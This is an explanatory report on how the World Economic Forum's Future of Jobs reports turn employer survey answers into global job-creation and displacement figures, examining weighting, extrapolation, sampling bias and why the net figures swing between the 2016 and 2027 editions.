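# How accurate and reliable are the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs projections?

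## How the report turns employers' answers into job numbers

The World Economic Forum, the foundation that holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, published *The Future of Jobs* in January 2016. The report used a survey of large employers to estimate how new technology and other forces would change employment over the following years. Five editions have followed, with the years 2018, 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2027 in their titles. The 2027 edition came out on 3 December 2026.

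The best-known numbers in each edition are estimates of how many jobs employers will add ("jobs created") and remove ("jobs displaced") over the forecast period, usually about five years. The net figure is jobs created minus jobs displaced. In the 2025 edition, the Forum expected 170 million jobs to be created worldwide by 2030 and 92 million to be displaced, a net gain of 78 million. These estimates cover changes in the number of jobs, so they leave out ordinary turnover, when people change employers for their own reasons.

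The Forum itself calculates the global job totals, by combining percentages that employers give for their own workforces with counts of the world's employees by occupation from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. The totals are contestable mainly because of how the Forum combines the two.

### Who answers, and what they answer

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) draws on a 38-question survey that 1,043 companies answered between May and September 2024. Together, these companies employed 14.1 million people, or about 13,500 each on average. Chief executives and heads of personnel, learning or strategy filled in the survey. The Forum reached them through its own network and national partners such as business schools and employers' associations. It set a threshold of 500 employees, which leaves out small firms and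 informal work.

The questionnaire has five parts. Executives say which macrotrends (broad forces such as new technology, an ageing population or slower economic growth) will transform their business. They say which jobs will grow or shrink, which skills they will need, and how they plan to recruit and train. They also estimate task shares, the proportions of work tasks done by people, by machines and by both together. In 2024, employers estimated on average that 47% of tasks were done mainly by people, 22% mainly by machines and 30% by a combination, and they expected a nearly even three-way split by 2030. The published calculation of job totals uses the answers about jobs, not the task shares.

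In those questions each firm picks roles from a standard list, which the Forum adapted from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. It sorts them into four groups, with up to five roles in each:

- main roles that it expects to grow over the next five years
- main roles that it expects to decline
- main roles that it expects to stay stable
- roles that are small at present but strategically important and growing

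The firm then states what share of its workforce each group makes up today and estimates how much the two growing groups will grow and the declining group will shrink. The Forum sets the stable group's growth at zero.

According to the appendix, a firm gives these estimates for a group of roles, not for each role in it. If a retailer lists delivery drivers and data analysts among its growing roles and expects that group to grow by 15%, it would contribute 15% to the calculation for each role. If a firm employs people in a role but does not list it, the firm is left out of that role's calculation rather than counted as zero, so each role's forecast comes only from the firms that listed it.

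### From the answers to a growth rate

For every role with enough answers, the Forum averages the growth estimates from the firms that expect it to grow, and separately averages the declines from the firms that expect it to shrink. It then combines the two averages with the stable answers. Written as a formula, the description in the appendix comes to roughly this:

net growth rate = (a × G − b × D) / (a + b + c)

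G is the average growth, D is the average decline, and a, b and c are the weights of the firms that expect growth, decline and stability, respectively.

It is hard to tell what those weights are. The appendix first says that the Forum weights the averages by "the number of respondents who consider this role as growing and stable". Read literally, that omits the firms that expect decline, presumably by mistake. The same sentence then describes a denominator made of "total workforce shares". So a, b and c could be counts of firms or sums of the workforce fractions that the firms reported.

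The difference can be large. Suppose ten firms name a role. Six expect it to grow, by 20% on average, two expect it to shrink by 10%, and two expect no change. If each firm counts once, the net growth rate is (6 × 20 − 2 × 10) / 10, or 10%. Now suppose the role makes up 5% of the workforce at each firm that expects growth, 20% at each that expects decline, and 15% at each that expects no change. Weighted by those shares, the totals for growth, decline and no change (a, b and c) become 30, 40 and 30, and the rate falls to (30 × 20 − 40 × 10) / 100, or 2%. For an occupation with 50 million employees worldwide, the first reading gives 5 million additional jobs and the second gives 1 million. These numbers are invented, and the two readings may be much closer in the real data, but the published wording doesn't make clear which one the Forum used.

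Bigger employers don't seem to get more weight under either reading. A workforce fraction is a share of a firm's own staff, so a company with 600 employees can count for as much as one with 600,000.

### From growth rates to millions of jobs

The next step is multiplication. The Forum takes the number of people who work in each role worldwide, multiplies it by the role's net growth rate, and adds up the results:

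net figure = sum over all roles of (net growth rate × current employees in the role)

An occupation's current size can affect the total more than its growth rate does. The World Economic Forum put the number of farmworkers at more than 200 million and expected 35 million more by 2030, which implies a growth rate of at most about 17%. Those 35 million equal about 45% of the projected net increase in jobs. Several technology roles had higher growth rates but far smaller effects on the total.

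The appendix does not describe the extra step needed to calculate jobs created and jobs displaced. The results chapter gives growth and decline separately for each role, so the most likely method is to calculate the two parts of the formula separately. In the invented example, with each firm counted once, the growth part is 12% and the decline part is 2%. An occupation of 50 million would then add 6 million to jobs created and 1 million to jobs displaced. If the Forum does this, some of the 170 million jobs created and 92 million displaced reflect disagreement among employers about the same occupation, as well as movement from shrinking occupations to growing ones.

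Employers also say which macrotrends are behind the changes, and the Forum uses their answers to estimate how many jobs each trend will create or displace. For example, it projected that artificial intelligence and information processing would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million by 2030. The appendix does not explain how the Forum divides a role's gains and losses among several trends, so the figures for each trend are harder to check than the totals.

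The employment counts are also approximate. The ILO data that the Forum used sort employees into a few dozen broad occupational groups, but the survey's roles are much narrower, such as software developers or legal secretaries. To connect the two, the Forum modified and extended a conversion table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It does not say how it split the workers in a broad group among the narrower roles. An error in that split would change a role's estimated number of jobs but not its growth rate.

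China required a larger adjustment, because the ILO's data on employment by occupation do not include it. The Forum worked out China's share of global employment and scaled up the figures for other countries accordingly, assuming that China has the same mix of occupations as the world. This raised the base by about 27%, from 2.18 billion employees to 2.76 billion. If the multiplier applies equally to every occupation, as that assumption implies, about a fifth of each global total comes from this adjustment, or some 36 million of the 170 million jobs created and 19 million of the 92 million displaced. The weak point is the assumed mix of occupations, not the size of China's workforce. If an occupation is much more or less common in China than elsewhere, the Forum would be multiplying its growth rate by the wrong number of people.

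### Percentages of what

The 2025 edition's covered employment consists of the 1.18 billion employees in roles for which the Forum had enough survey answers to make estimates. The other 1.58 billion employees in the base, more than half, work in roles with too little data.

The 2025 edition nevertheless describes the 170 million jobs created as 14% of "today's total employment". That percentage is correct only if the total is covered employment. The jobs would be about 6% of the full base of 2.76 billion.

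| 2025 edition | Millions of jobs | Share of covered employment (1.18 billion) | Share of full base (2.76 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs created | 170 | 14% | 6% |
| Jobs displaced | 92 | 8% | 3% |
| Net figure | 78 | 7% | 3% |

The same mistake affects the edition's statement that job creation and displacement together will amount to 22% of today's formal jobs. As a share of the full base, the figure is between 9% and 10%.

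The right-hand column counts every job outside the covered roles as unchanged, although the survey has no estimate for those jobs, so it should not be treated as the corrected forecast. The percentages on covered employment are sound descriptions of the covered roles, but they are mislabelled. The World Economic Forum warned that conclusions about this subset of workers "should not be treated as comprehensive", but the warning comes a few paragraphs after the percentages, so readers who stop at the headline figures will miss it.

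### The 2018 calculation

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) used a cruder method to reach its totals, which makes it easy to see the extrapolation from the surveyed firms to a much larger number of workers. The report drew on 313 companies with just over 15 million employees. These companies expected emerging roles to rise from 16% to 27% of their workforce by 2022, and declining roles to fall from 31% to 21%. The Forum translated these expectations into 1.74 million jobs gained and 0.98 million lost at the surveyed firms.

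It then published global figures of 133 million and 75 million. Both are about 76 times the numbers for the surveyed firms, so each job those firms expected to add or cut became about 76 jobs in the headline figures.

According to a footnote, the Forum calculated the larger number of workers from ILO figures for employment outside agriculture, using the estimate for 2018 and the projection for 2022. It reduced these figures to the share employed by large businesses, using estimates from the World Bank, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Eurostat (the European Union's statistical office), and assumed that this share would stay constant. The Forum presented the result as one of "a range of estimates" of what might happen.

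The published job losses don't match the percentages in the text, even before the Forum scales its figures up to the world. Applied directly to 15 million workers, the stated 11% growth gives 1.65 million jobs gained, close to the published 1.74 million, but the stated 10% decline gives 1.5 million lost, where the Forum has 0.98 million. Growth in the total workforce might explain part of the gap, because a declining role's smaller share of a larger workforce means fewer lost jobs. The Forum may also have weighted large and small firms differently in the two sets of figures, but neither explanation is given in the passage. The gap has a large effect on the net figure, which is a small difference between two large numbers. The direct calculation leaves a net gain of 0.15 million jobs in the surveyed firms, against 0.76 million in the published version. Multiplied by 76, that is about 11 million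 jobs worldwide instead of 58 million.

By 2025 the Forum was calculating a separate rate for each role instead of applying one set of percentages to one large workforce. This is an improvement, since a forecast for cashiers now affects only the number of cashiers. But the Forum now extrapolates further beyond the firms that answered. In 2018 it extrapolated only to large firms outside agriculture. The workforce it used in 2025 includes farmworkers, and the appendix mentions no adjustment for employer size, so the expectations of firms with at least 500 employees also determine the forecast for people who work in small firms.

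### What is known about the 2027 calculation

The World Economic Forum's newest edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), draws on a larger survey of more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers. It projects that 217 million jobs will be created and 128 million displaced by 2032. Searches found no methodology appendix for this edition, so it is unclear whether the Forum changed the formula, the treatment of China or the rules for including a role.

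The World Economic Forum describes the net gain of 89 million jobs as 6% of "today's total employment", the same phrase as in 2025. Allowing for rounding, this implies a base of 1.4 to 1.6 billion employees. That is far below the previous edition's full base of 2.76 billion and somewhat above its covered employment, so the percentage again seems to refer only to the roles with enough answers. A brief Chinese news summary, 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), also describes the 6% as a share of covered employment. If that is right, the 2027 estimates cover perhaps 200 to 400 million more employees than those of 2025, and part of the rise in jobs created, from 170 to 217 million, could come from the wider coverage alone.

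## What a survey of large employers can tell us about future jobs

Multiplying employers' growth estimates by the world's workforce makes sense only if executives know roughly how many people their own firm will employ in each job five years from now, and if the firms that answer the survey roughly resemble those that don't. Research on executives' predictions gives some support to the first assumption, although it mostly covers forecasts one year ahead, and the second assumption is harder to defend.

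### Plans, expectations and forecasts

An executive who writes that a group of jobs will grow by 15% could be reporting a plan, an expectation or a forecast. A plan is hiring that the board has approved, and the number stands until someone changes the decision. An expectation is what the executive believes will happen given likely sales, competition and interest rates. A forecast, in the strict sense, is an estimate that gives some idea of how likely other outcomes are and that someone can later check. For example, a firm might plan to hire 1,000 engineers, expect to find only 700, and see a one-in-four chance of a recession in which it hires fewer than 400.

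The World Economic Forum's surveys mix employers' plans with their expectations. The Forum designed the 2025 survey to represent "the current strategies, projections and estimates of global businesses". Plans are probably firmest for the next year or two, because few firms budget much further ahead. By the fifth year the answer must be mostly expectation, and the firm gives it as a single growth figure for up to five roles at once, with no range.

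Firms also have little incentive to answer accurately, since nobody there loses anything if the answer turns out wrong. A head of personnel may not want to put large job cuts in writing, and a firm that wants to look modern may exaggerate how many AI specialists it will hire. Few executives will predict that their company will fail. These biases would push the net jobs figure up, though it's hard to say by how much.

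### How well executives predict their own staffing

Some of the best evidence comes from central bank surveys. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta started its Survey of Business Uncertainty in 2014 and now gets about 1,000 responses a month from senior executives at US firms. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel gets about 2,500 a month from UK firms. Once a quarter, executives in both panels predict their firm's employment growth over the next 12 months, and a year later researchers compare the prediction with the outcome.

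*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on 40,717 employment forecasts by firms. On average, a firm that expected one percentage point more employment growth than another went on to grow by 0.47 points more, so the forecasts do help predict which firms will grow.

The paper calls these forecasts accurate, which seems generous. If executives were right on average at every level of expected growth, the figure would be 1, not 0.47. The gaps between firms' forecasts were about twice as large as the gaps in growth that followed. Careless answers could explain part of this. The chart also plots averages for groups of firms with similar forecasts, which hides how far off a single firm's forecast can be.

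The Forum's published method does not correct for this exaggeration. Suppose executives expect one occupation to grow by 20% and another to shrink by 10%. If their answers overstated differences as much as the one-year forecasts do, the 30-point gap would turn out to be about 14 points. It is uncertain whether they do, because the 0.47 figure is for a firm's total staff one year ahead, while the Forum's projections are for particular jobs over five years. Errors have longer to build up over five years, but some one-year surprises, such as a hiring round that slips from December to February, would even out.

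Yotzov and colleagues also show that growth in their US and UK panels follows official figures for output and employment over about a decade. But they first rescaled the survey data to match the average and variability of the official series. The comparison can therefore show whether the ups and downs coincide, but not whether the survey gets the level of growth right, which is what matters for a projection of millions of jobs.

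*Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) compares what British firms expected in one survey with what they reported in another the following year. On average, employment forecasts were right for retailers, 2% too low for electronics firms and 5% too low for restaurants, and these average errors were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Individual firms' forecasts were much less accurate. The spread of their errors, apparently given as a standard deviation, was about 21% for retailers, 35% for electronics firms and 44% for restaurants.

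This is fairly good news for the Forum, which needs only the average to be right. Errors cancel when one firm hires too many people and another too few, but not when a whole industry misjudges the same thing. In the same data, restaurants underestimated their sales by about 18% on average, and surveying more restaurants would not have helped. Over five years, the big surprises, such as a pandemic or a sudden jump in what software can do, are likely to cause such shared errors.

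For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had made no difference to their firm's employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, though 63% expected no effect. Most of those who did expect an effect had not yet seen one in their own firm, so executives' record of forecasting ordinary growth may be a poor guide to how well they can forecast AI's effect on jobs.

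Executives' expectations also changed quickly. In early 2025, UK executives on the Bank of England's panel expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years. Around the end of that year, they expected a cut of 1.4%. The Forum surveys only executives, whose expectations can differ from those of employees. US executives expected a cut of 1.2%, while US employees who answered the same question about their own employers expected a rise of 0.5%.

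### Adding firms together

Executives' forecasts for their own firms may not add up to an accurate forecast for the economy. Two supermarket chains can each plan to take customers from the other, but they can't both succeed. Even correct forecasts can mislead, because a company can raise its headcount by buying a rival, which creates no jobs, or reduce it by handing work to contractors. In the 2018 edition, the World Economic Forum reported that firms expected to use more contractors for specialised tasks. When a job moves from a large firm to a small supplier, it appears as a loss in the survey, although someone still does the work.

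Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own survey. They convert the expected 0.7% cut into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, but they note that AI could also raise employment at new firms, which are outside their sample. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that might follow if AI lowers prices or raises incomes, because they did not ask executives to allow for them.

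By contrast, the Forum's 2027 edition projects that AI will add a net 0.4 million jobs worldwide by 2032. The two results are not directly comparable. *Firm Data on AI* covers four rich countries over three years and asks about AI's effect on the firm's total staff. The Forum asks which roles will grow or shrink and then attributes the changes to different trends. Still, whether employers appear to expect AI to add or remove jobs depends on which question they are asked.

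The share of executives who expect AI to displace jobs does not show how many jobs will be lost. In the Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, published in January 2026, 54% of executives expected AI to displace jobs and 24% expected it to create them. This does not necessarily contradict the 2025 edition of the Future of Jobs report, in which AI creates slightly more jobs than it displaces. If 54 firms each cut ten jobs and 24 firms each add thirty, employment rises by 180.

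In the World Economic Forum's 2018 edition, half of the companies expected automation to lead to some reduction in their full-time workforce, and only a little more than a quarter expected it to create new roles. The same edition projected 58 million more jobs worldwide. These results differ partly because the job totals include growth for any reason, while the percentages concern only automation.

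### Who is in the sample

The World Economic Forum deliberately surveys large companies. For the 2025 edition, it asked its national partners to approach the largest multinational and national companies, with at least 500 employees. More than half of the firms that answered operate in more than one country. Each respondent could associate itself with up to ten economies and three industries, so one multinational's answers can count towards the results for ten countries.

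The Forum says the 55 economies in its survey represent 88% of global GDP, but the surveyed companies employ 14.1 million people, about 0.5% of the 2.76 billion employees in the Forum's full base. A good opinion poll can describe a country of 50 million with 1,000 interviews because the pollster picks people at random. The Forum instead heard from companies that it or its partners could reach and that chose to reply. The appendix gives no response rate.

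It gives no margin of error either, and an ordinary one would not mean much here. For an average, the usual 95% margin is

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much the firms disagree, and n is the number of firms. Suppose 50 firms name a role and their growth estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin is then about 5.5 points either way. For an occupation with 50 million employees, that is nearly 3 million jobs. These numbers are invented, because the appendix doesn't report how many firms named each role or how far apart their answers were. They do suggest that some of the Forum's figures for single occupations would be rough even with a random sample.

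The formula measures only random sampling error, and it assumes that every employer had a known chance of selection. It doesn't measure the error that comes from surveying the wrong mix of firms. That error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the increase from 1,043 companies in the 2025 edition to more than 1,500 in the 2027 edition helps less than it seems to, unless the new firms are of a different kind.

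Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. The Forum's scaling does something similar for occupations, but it doesn't adjust for differences between countries within an occupation or, as far as the appendix shows, for employer size. For example, it assigns nurses in village clinics the same growth rate as nurses in the organisations that answered the survey.

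The large-firm sample could bias the results in either direction. Among UK firms, Yotzov and colleagues found that larger companies expected AI to cut more jobs, even after allowing for industry and other differences. A survey without small firms could therefore exaggerate the losses from AI. But leading companies have usually grown, and their executives may expect to keep growing at smaller competitors' expense. The Forum would then count the jobs that leading companies expect to add but miss those their smaller competitors would lose.

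### The farmworker example

This matters most for farm work. The projected 35 million extra farmworkers account for nearly half of the 2025 edition's net gain in jobs. The World Economic Forum attributed this growth mainly to efforts to cut carbon emissions and adapt to climate change, and partly to wider digital access and the rising cost of living.

The companies behind that estimate generally have formal payrolls and at least 500 employees, whereas families run most of the world's farms, and many of the labourers they hire have no written contract. The Forum's employment base excludes self-employed people, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but employees can also work informally. A plantation company's hiring plans are weak evidence about a labourer who works for a different smallholder each month. If the company expands by buying out small farms, its workforce can grow while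 the number of people in farming falls.

The Forum's projected growth in farm jobs also goes against the long-run trend. The ILO estimates that agriculture's share of world employment fell from roughly 40% in 2000 to about a quarter by the early 2020s. This doesn't refute the projection, because paid farm jobs could grow while family farming shrinks. But the projection requires an occupation of more than 200 million people to grow by around 3% a year, and that claim needs stronger evidence than the opinions of large firms.

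The projected net gain of 78 million jobs depends heavily on growth in the number of farmworkers. If that number stayed the same and every other projection came true, the net gain would be 43 million. If it fell by 5%, or about 10 million, the net gain would be 33 million.

In the next edition, agricultural workers again had the largest projected gain of any occupation, but it was only 12 million jobs by 2032, about two thirds less than in the previous edition (Gibson, 2026, *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*). The two forecasts cover different five-year periods, and the Forum may have defined the occupation differently. Even so, it's hard to think of anything in world farming between 2024 and 2026 that would remove 23 million future jobs. A change in which firms answered, or in how the Forum counted, seems more likely.

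Excluding farmworkers also makes the increase between the two editions larger. The headline net figure rose from 78 million to 89 million, while the figure without farmworkers rose from 43 million to 77 million.

### Jobs that existing firms can't see

Some critics object to surveying established companies at all. Oram (2018), in *The future of work goes beyond the predictions*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, argued that the 2018 survey could not capture jobs in companies that did not exist yet. He also argued that it paid little attention to nonprofits and the informal economy, which by the estimates he cites accounts for 30% to 80% of all employment. He thought people without prospects in large corporations would end up in these parts of the economy, and that the number of new jobs could be far greater than the Forum predicted.

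Oram is right that a survey of existing firms misses new ones, and *Firm Data on AI* makes the same point about its own survey. But this doesn't necessarily make the Forum's net figure too low, because new companies also take business from old ones, and Oram himself worried that more efficient large firms could put informal businesses out of work. The 2025 edition still misses new companies and informal work, but it has separate categories for education, healthcare and the public sector, so Oram's point about nonprofits is weaker than it was.

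An article on the technology site HackerNoon raised the opposite concern about the same edition, that the Forum could be too optimistic because automation may destroy the jobs it has just created. Its example is Uber, which had given work to more than two million drivers while investing in driverless cars. The article also argued that many displaced workers could not learn the new jobs in time, and that a shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to automate.

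The Uber example is about the length of the forecast, since an executive can be right that a job will grow for five years even if it disappears in the seventh. The argument about retraining is a more direct challenge, because an executive's growth estimate may reflect the people a firm wants to employ rather than those it will find. The Forum's 2027 edition gives some grounds for concern, reporting that employers expect 14 in every 100 workers to need training that they are unlikely to get, up from 11 in 2025, and that the skills firms need most are among the hardest to hire. If the vacancies stay empty, some of the 217 million projected new jobs will never be filled.

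The Forum has answered the complaint about large firms, most fully in its 2018 edition. It accepted that large multinationals directly employ only a minority of the world's workers, but argued that they "often act as anchors for local firm ecosystems", buying from smaller businesses, adopting new technology early and influencing which skills other employers look for. It described the findings as "not foregone conclusions but trends" that emerge from companies' decisions. It also granted that a study of smaller firms, or one that paid more attention to health, care and education, might show further job creation. Oram made a similar argument ten days after the edition came out.

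Surveying large employers is reasonable because, if they adopt a technology first, their answers may well show which skills and occupations other firms will want later. This argument is weaker support for applying the same growth rate to everyone else, since a small firm might follow a large one after several years, take over the work that the large one drops, or lose its staff to it. The argument therefore fits the 2018 totals, which covered only large firms, better than the 2025 ones.

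## Why the net figure rises and falls between editions

The Forum's net figure has switched between a gain and a loss three times in six editions. In 2023 the Forum projected a loss of 14 million jobs, and 20 months later it projected a gain of 78 million. Changes of method explain much of this movement. The editions count such different things that the swings are weak evidence that employers' views changed.

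In the table, jobs and workers represented are in millions. "Implied" marks an estimate worked out from the Forum's other numbers.

| Edition | Forecast period | Firms | Workers represented | Economies | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net figure | Employment base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 371 | 13.5 | 15 | 2.0 | 7.1 | −5.1 | 1.86 billion, or 1.08 billion without China |
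| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 313 | 15 | 20 | 133 | 75 | +58 | Large firms outside agriculture, about 1.15 billion (implied) |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 291 | 7.7 | 26 | 97 | 85 | +12 | About 1.5 billion (implied) |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 803 | 11.3 | 45 | 69 | 83 | −14 | 673 million (covered employment) |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 1,043 | 14.1 | 55 | 170 | 92 | +78 | 1.18 billion (covered employment) |
| 2027 | 2027–2032 | 1,500+ | 24+ | 55 | 217 | 128 | +89 | 1.4 to 1.6 billion (implied) |

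### From 2016 to 2018

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) gives enough detail to redo its calculation. The Forum took the workforce in each "job family", a broad group of occupations, and multiplied it by the growth rate that employers expected. Office and administrative work employed 96.9 million people, and employers expected it to shrink by 4.91%, a loss of 4.76 million jobs. Computer and mathematical work employed 12.6 million, and they expected it to grow by 3.21%, a gain of 0.4 million. The Forum published results for twelve families. It projected that six would gain 2.0 million jobs in total and the other six would lose a little over 7.1 million.

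Gains and losses within a job family therefore cancelled out before the Forum counted jobs created and displaced. If banks hired 100,000 clerks while insurers dismissed 150,000, the 2016 method would show 50,000 jobs displaced and none created.

The twelve families in the job totals also leave out more than half of the workforce in the Forum's own chart. Farming, hospitality, transport, personal care, healthcare and two other families employed 562 million of its 1.08 billion people. Later editions projected some of their largest gains in these omitted families, for farmworkers, delivery drivers and nurses. The 2016 figure is therefore mostly a forecast about office work, and without the office family the net loss shrinks from 5.1 million to 0.4 million jobs.

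Projected job gains and losses totalled 208 million in the 2018 edition, compared with 9 million in the 2016 edition. These totals are roughly 18% and 2% of the workforces used in the calculations. Executives can't have changed their minds that much in three years, so most of the increase must come from changes in the method.

The World Economic Forum gave a different explanation in its press release for that edition, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), writing that the outlook had improved because businesses now had "a much greater understanding of the opportunities made available by technology". They may have, but the executives of 2016 were already fairly optimistic about technology. On average, they expected technological trends to raise employment by 2.0%, and demographic and social trends to raise it by 1.5%. They expected growth in eight of nine industries. The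 World Economic Forum described the outlook across most industries as "modestly positive" in the same report that projected five million lost jobs. Both results can be true because the job total gives a large job family, such as office work, much more weight than a small one, such as computing.

### The small gain of 2020

Two years later the net figure fell from 58 million to 12 million. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), employers expected emerging roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5% of their workforce by 2025, and declining roles to fall from 15.4% to 9%. Both starting shares were about half those in the 2018 survey. Workforces don't change that fast, so either the firms that answered or the way they classified their jobs must have been quite different from 2018.

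The expected fall of 6.4 percentage points is also larger than the expected rise of 5.7 points. Applied to a workforce of constant size, these shares give a net loss, yet the Forum published a gain. Its chapter on the results doesn't explain why. The published totals fit if the Forum assumed that the whole workforce would grow from 1,467 million to 1,566 million people:

jobs created = 13.5% × 1,566 − 7.8% × 1,467 = 97 million

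jobs displaced = 15.4% × 1,467 − 9% × 1,566 = 85 million

This is a reconstruction, and two unknown numbers can nearly always be chosen to match two totals. But it implies workforce growth of 1.3% a year, which is realistic, and in 2018 the Forum had used a projection of the future workforce. Without that growth, the same survey answers would give a net loss of about 10 million jobs. If the reconstruction is right, the 2020 gain came from a labour force projection rather than from employers' answers.

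### The loss of 2023 and the gain of 2025

The 2018 and 2020 editions tied their totals to the changing division of labour between people and machines. Zahidi (2023) wrote in the Forum's *Preface* that the next edition also considered the green transition, the wider economy and changes in supply chains. That edition appeared after a surge in inflation, and Horowitz (2023) reported for CNN in *14 million jobs worldwide will vanish in the next 5 years* that slower growth and high prices would drive losses.

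Horowitz also pointed out that employers had lowered their expectations for automation. In 2020 they had expected machines to do 47% of tasks by 2025, and now they expected 42% by 2027. Fear of machines is therefore a poor explanation for the net figure turning negative.

The economic outlook may explain some of the net loss projected in 2023 and some of the recovery in 2025. In the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum estimated that slower growth would create 2 million jobs and displace 3 million. But the Forum also changed its calculation in several ways between the two editions.

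The most visible change between the 2023 and 2025 editions is in covered employment, which rose from 673 million to 1.18 billion. A larger base magnifies a net gain or loss, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. At the 2023 rate of −2.1%, the wider coverage would have produced a loss of about 25 million jobs instead of 14 million. The 2025 edition projects a gain because the rate rose to +6.6%. Wider coverage could have raised the rate if the added workers were in occupations with better prospects. Farmworkers are the obvious candidates, but the 2025 edition shows a gain of 43 million jobs even without their projected growth.

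The Forum also became more willing to extrapolate. In 2023 it used only the countries for which the ILO had detailed counts of employees by occupation, and said that covering more would require unfounded assumptions. In 2025 it made such an assumption to add China. The 2023 edition also cited an ILO estimate of 1.74 billion employees worldwide, while the full base in 2025 was 2.76 billion. Paid employment didn't grow by a billion in two years, so the Forum must have changed its data or its definition, perhaps by including some self-employed people.

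The questionnaire also changed between 2023 and 2025, which probably raised the net figure. In 2023, firms sorted their roles into six groups of up to three roles, with two groups each for growth, decline and stability, so a firm could name six growing roles and six declining ones. The 2025 survey had four groups, two of them for growth, and a firm could name ten growing roles but only five declining ones. The effect on the net figure could be small if the Forum weighted roles by their share of the workforce, because the extra growth group was for roles that employ few people.

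The way firms expressed growth may matter more. In 2023 they gave each group's current share of their workforce and its expected share in 2027, while in 2025 they gave the current share and a growth rate. A change in share doesn't account for growth in the firm's total workforce. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff expects one group to grow from 300 people to 450, another to shrink from 300 to 250, and the remaining 400 jobs to stay unchanged. The growing group expands by 50%, but its share of the new workforce of 1,100 rises by only 36%, from 30% to 41%. The shrinking group loses 17% of its people, but its share falls by 24%.

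If the growing role employs 10 million people worldwide and the shrinking one employs 20 million, the true growth rates give a net gain of 1.7 million jobs, while the fractions give a net loss of 1.2 million.

The bias is reversed for a firm that expects to shrink, and it would not arise where executives answered in terms of today's workforce, as some may have. But the net loss projected in 2023 was only 2% of covered employment, so if most firms expected to grow, the use of fractions could account for much or all of it.

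### Subtracting one large estimate from another

Even with a constant method, the net figure would be sensitive to errors because it is the difference between two estimates that are often close together. A modest error in either estimate can be larger than the difference. In the 2020 edition, a 10% error in jobs created would have changed the net figure by 9.7 million, about four fifths of its published size.

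| Edition | Net figure (millions) | Change in jobs created that brings it to zero | Opposite errors in both estimates that bring it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −5.1 | +255% | 56% |
| 2018 | +58 | −44% | 28% |
| 2020 | +12 | −12% | 7% |
| 2023 | −14 | +20% | 9% |
| 2025 | +78 | −46% | 30% |
| 2027 | +89 | −41% | 26% |

The last column applies when the Forum overestimates one total and underestimates the other by the same percentage. Each value is the net figure, ignoring its sign, divided by the sum of jobs created and jobs displaced. A recession that employers didn't foresee would cause such errors, since firms would hire fewer people and dismiss more.

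The signs of the 2020 and 2023 figures therefore mean very little. Errors of under 10% in the estimates of jobs created and jobs lost could have turned the 2020 gain of 12 million into a loss, or the 2023 loss of 14 million into a gain. Farmworkers alone account for about a fifth of the jobs created in the 2025 edition. When the two totals are as close as they were in 2023, one doubtful estimate for an occupation of that size could change the projection from a net loss to a net gain.

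Ordinary errors are less likely to reverse the sign of the net figure in 2018, 2025 and 2027, but a bias that affects most of the answers still could. The large percentages for 2016 are less reassuring than they look because that edition left out so many occupations.

The 2025 and 2027 editions are the first consecutive editions with similar results. Jobs created are about 14% of covered employment in the 2025 edition and 14% to 16% of the implied base in the 2027 edition, and jobs displaced are 8% to 9% in both. The simplest explanation is that the Forum kept roughly the same method. That would fit the idea that changes in method caused much of the earlier variation. But this is only one pair, and the farmworker estimate fell by two thirds between the two editions.

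### When employers really do change their minds

Some changes between editions look like real changes in outlook. The 2023 edition listed graphic designers as a moderately growing occupation, but the 2025 edition placed them just outside the ten fastest-declining ones. The World Economic Forum called this "a major change" and suggested it might reflect generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work. Legal secretaries, who were not in the 2023 list of growing and declining jobs, ranked next to graphic designers in 2025.

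The timing supports the Forum's explanation. Firms answered the 2023 survey around the start of that year, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the next one in 2024. By then executives had seen what image generators could do. A different sample of firms could also have changed the projection for a single occupation. Comparing only the firms that answered both surveys would help separate the two causes.

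Updating a forecast in response to news is sensible, but a student who chose a design course in 2023 because of a forecast to 2027 would have seen it reversed before finishing the degree. The reversal hardly affects the net figure, because graphic design is a small occupation. The total can stay stable while the forecasts for particular jobs, which people choosing a career would use, change greatly.

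### AI's share of the 2027 figure

The net figure covers job changes from every macrotrend, so it is not a forecast of AI's effect on employment. Gibson reports that in the 2027 edition, employers expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million. Before rounding, the World Economic Forum puts the difference at a net gain of 0.4 million, less than half a percent of the 89 million. If AI displaced 3% more jobs than projected, its net effect would be negative.

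AI accounts for about 9% of all jobs created and 14% of all jobs displaced in these projections, more than any other trend. The 2025 edition projected that AI would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. Both figures have since risen sharply. The number of people AI affects has nearly doubled, while its net contribution has shrunk from 2 million jobs to almost nothing.

Growing working-age populations add 11.2 million jobs, the largest net gain from any one trend, although only 24% of employers named it as important. Climate and energy trends add another 10.1 million. According to 中财网, all technology trends together add 23 million, with strong contributions from cybersecurity and digital infrastructure.

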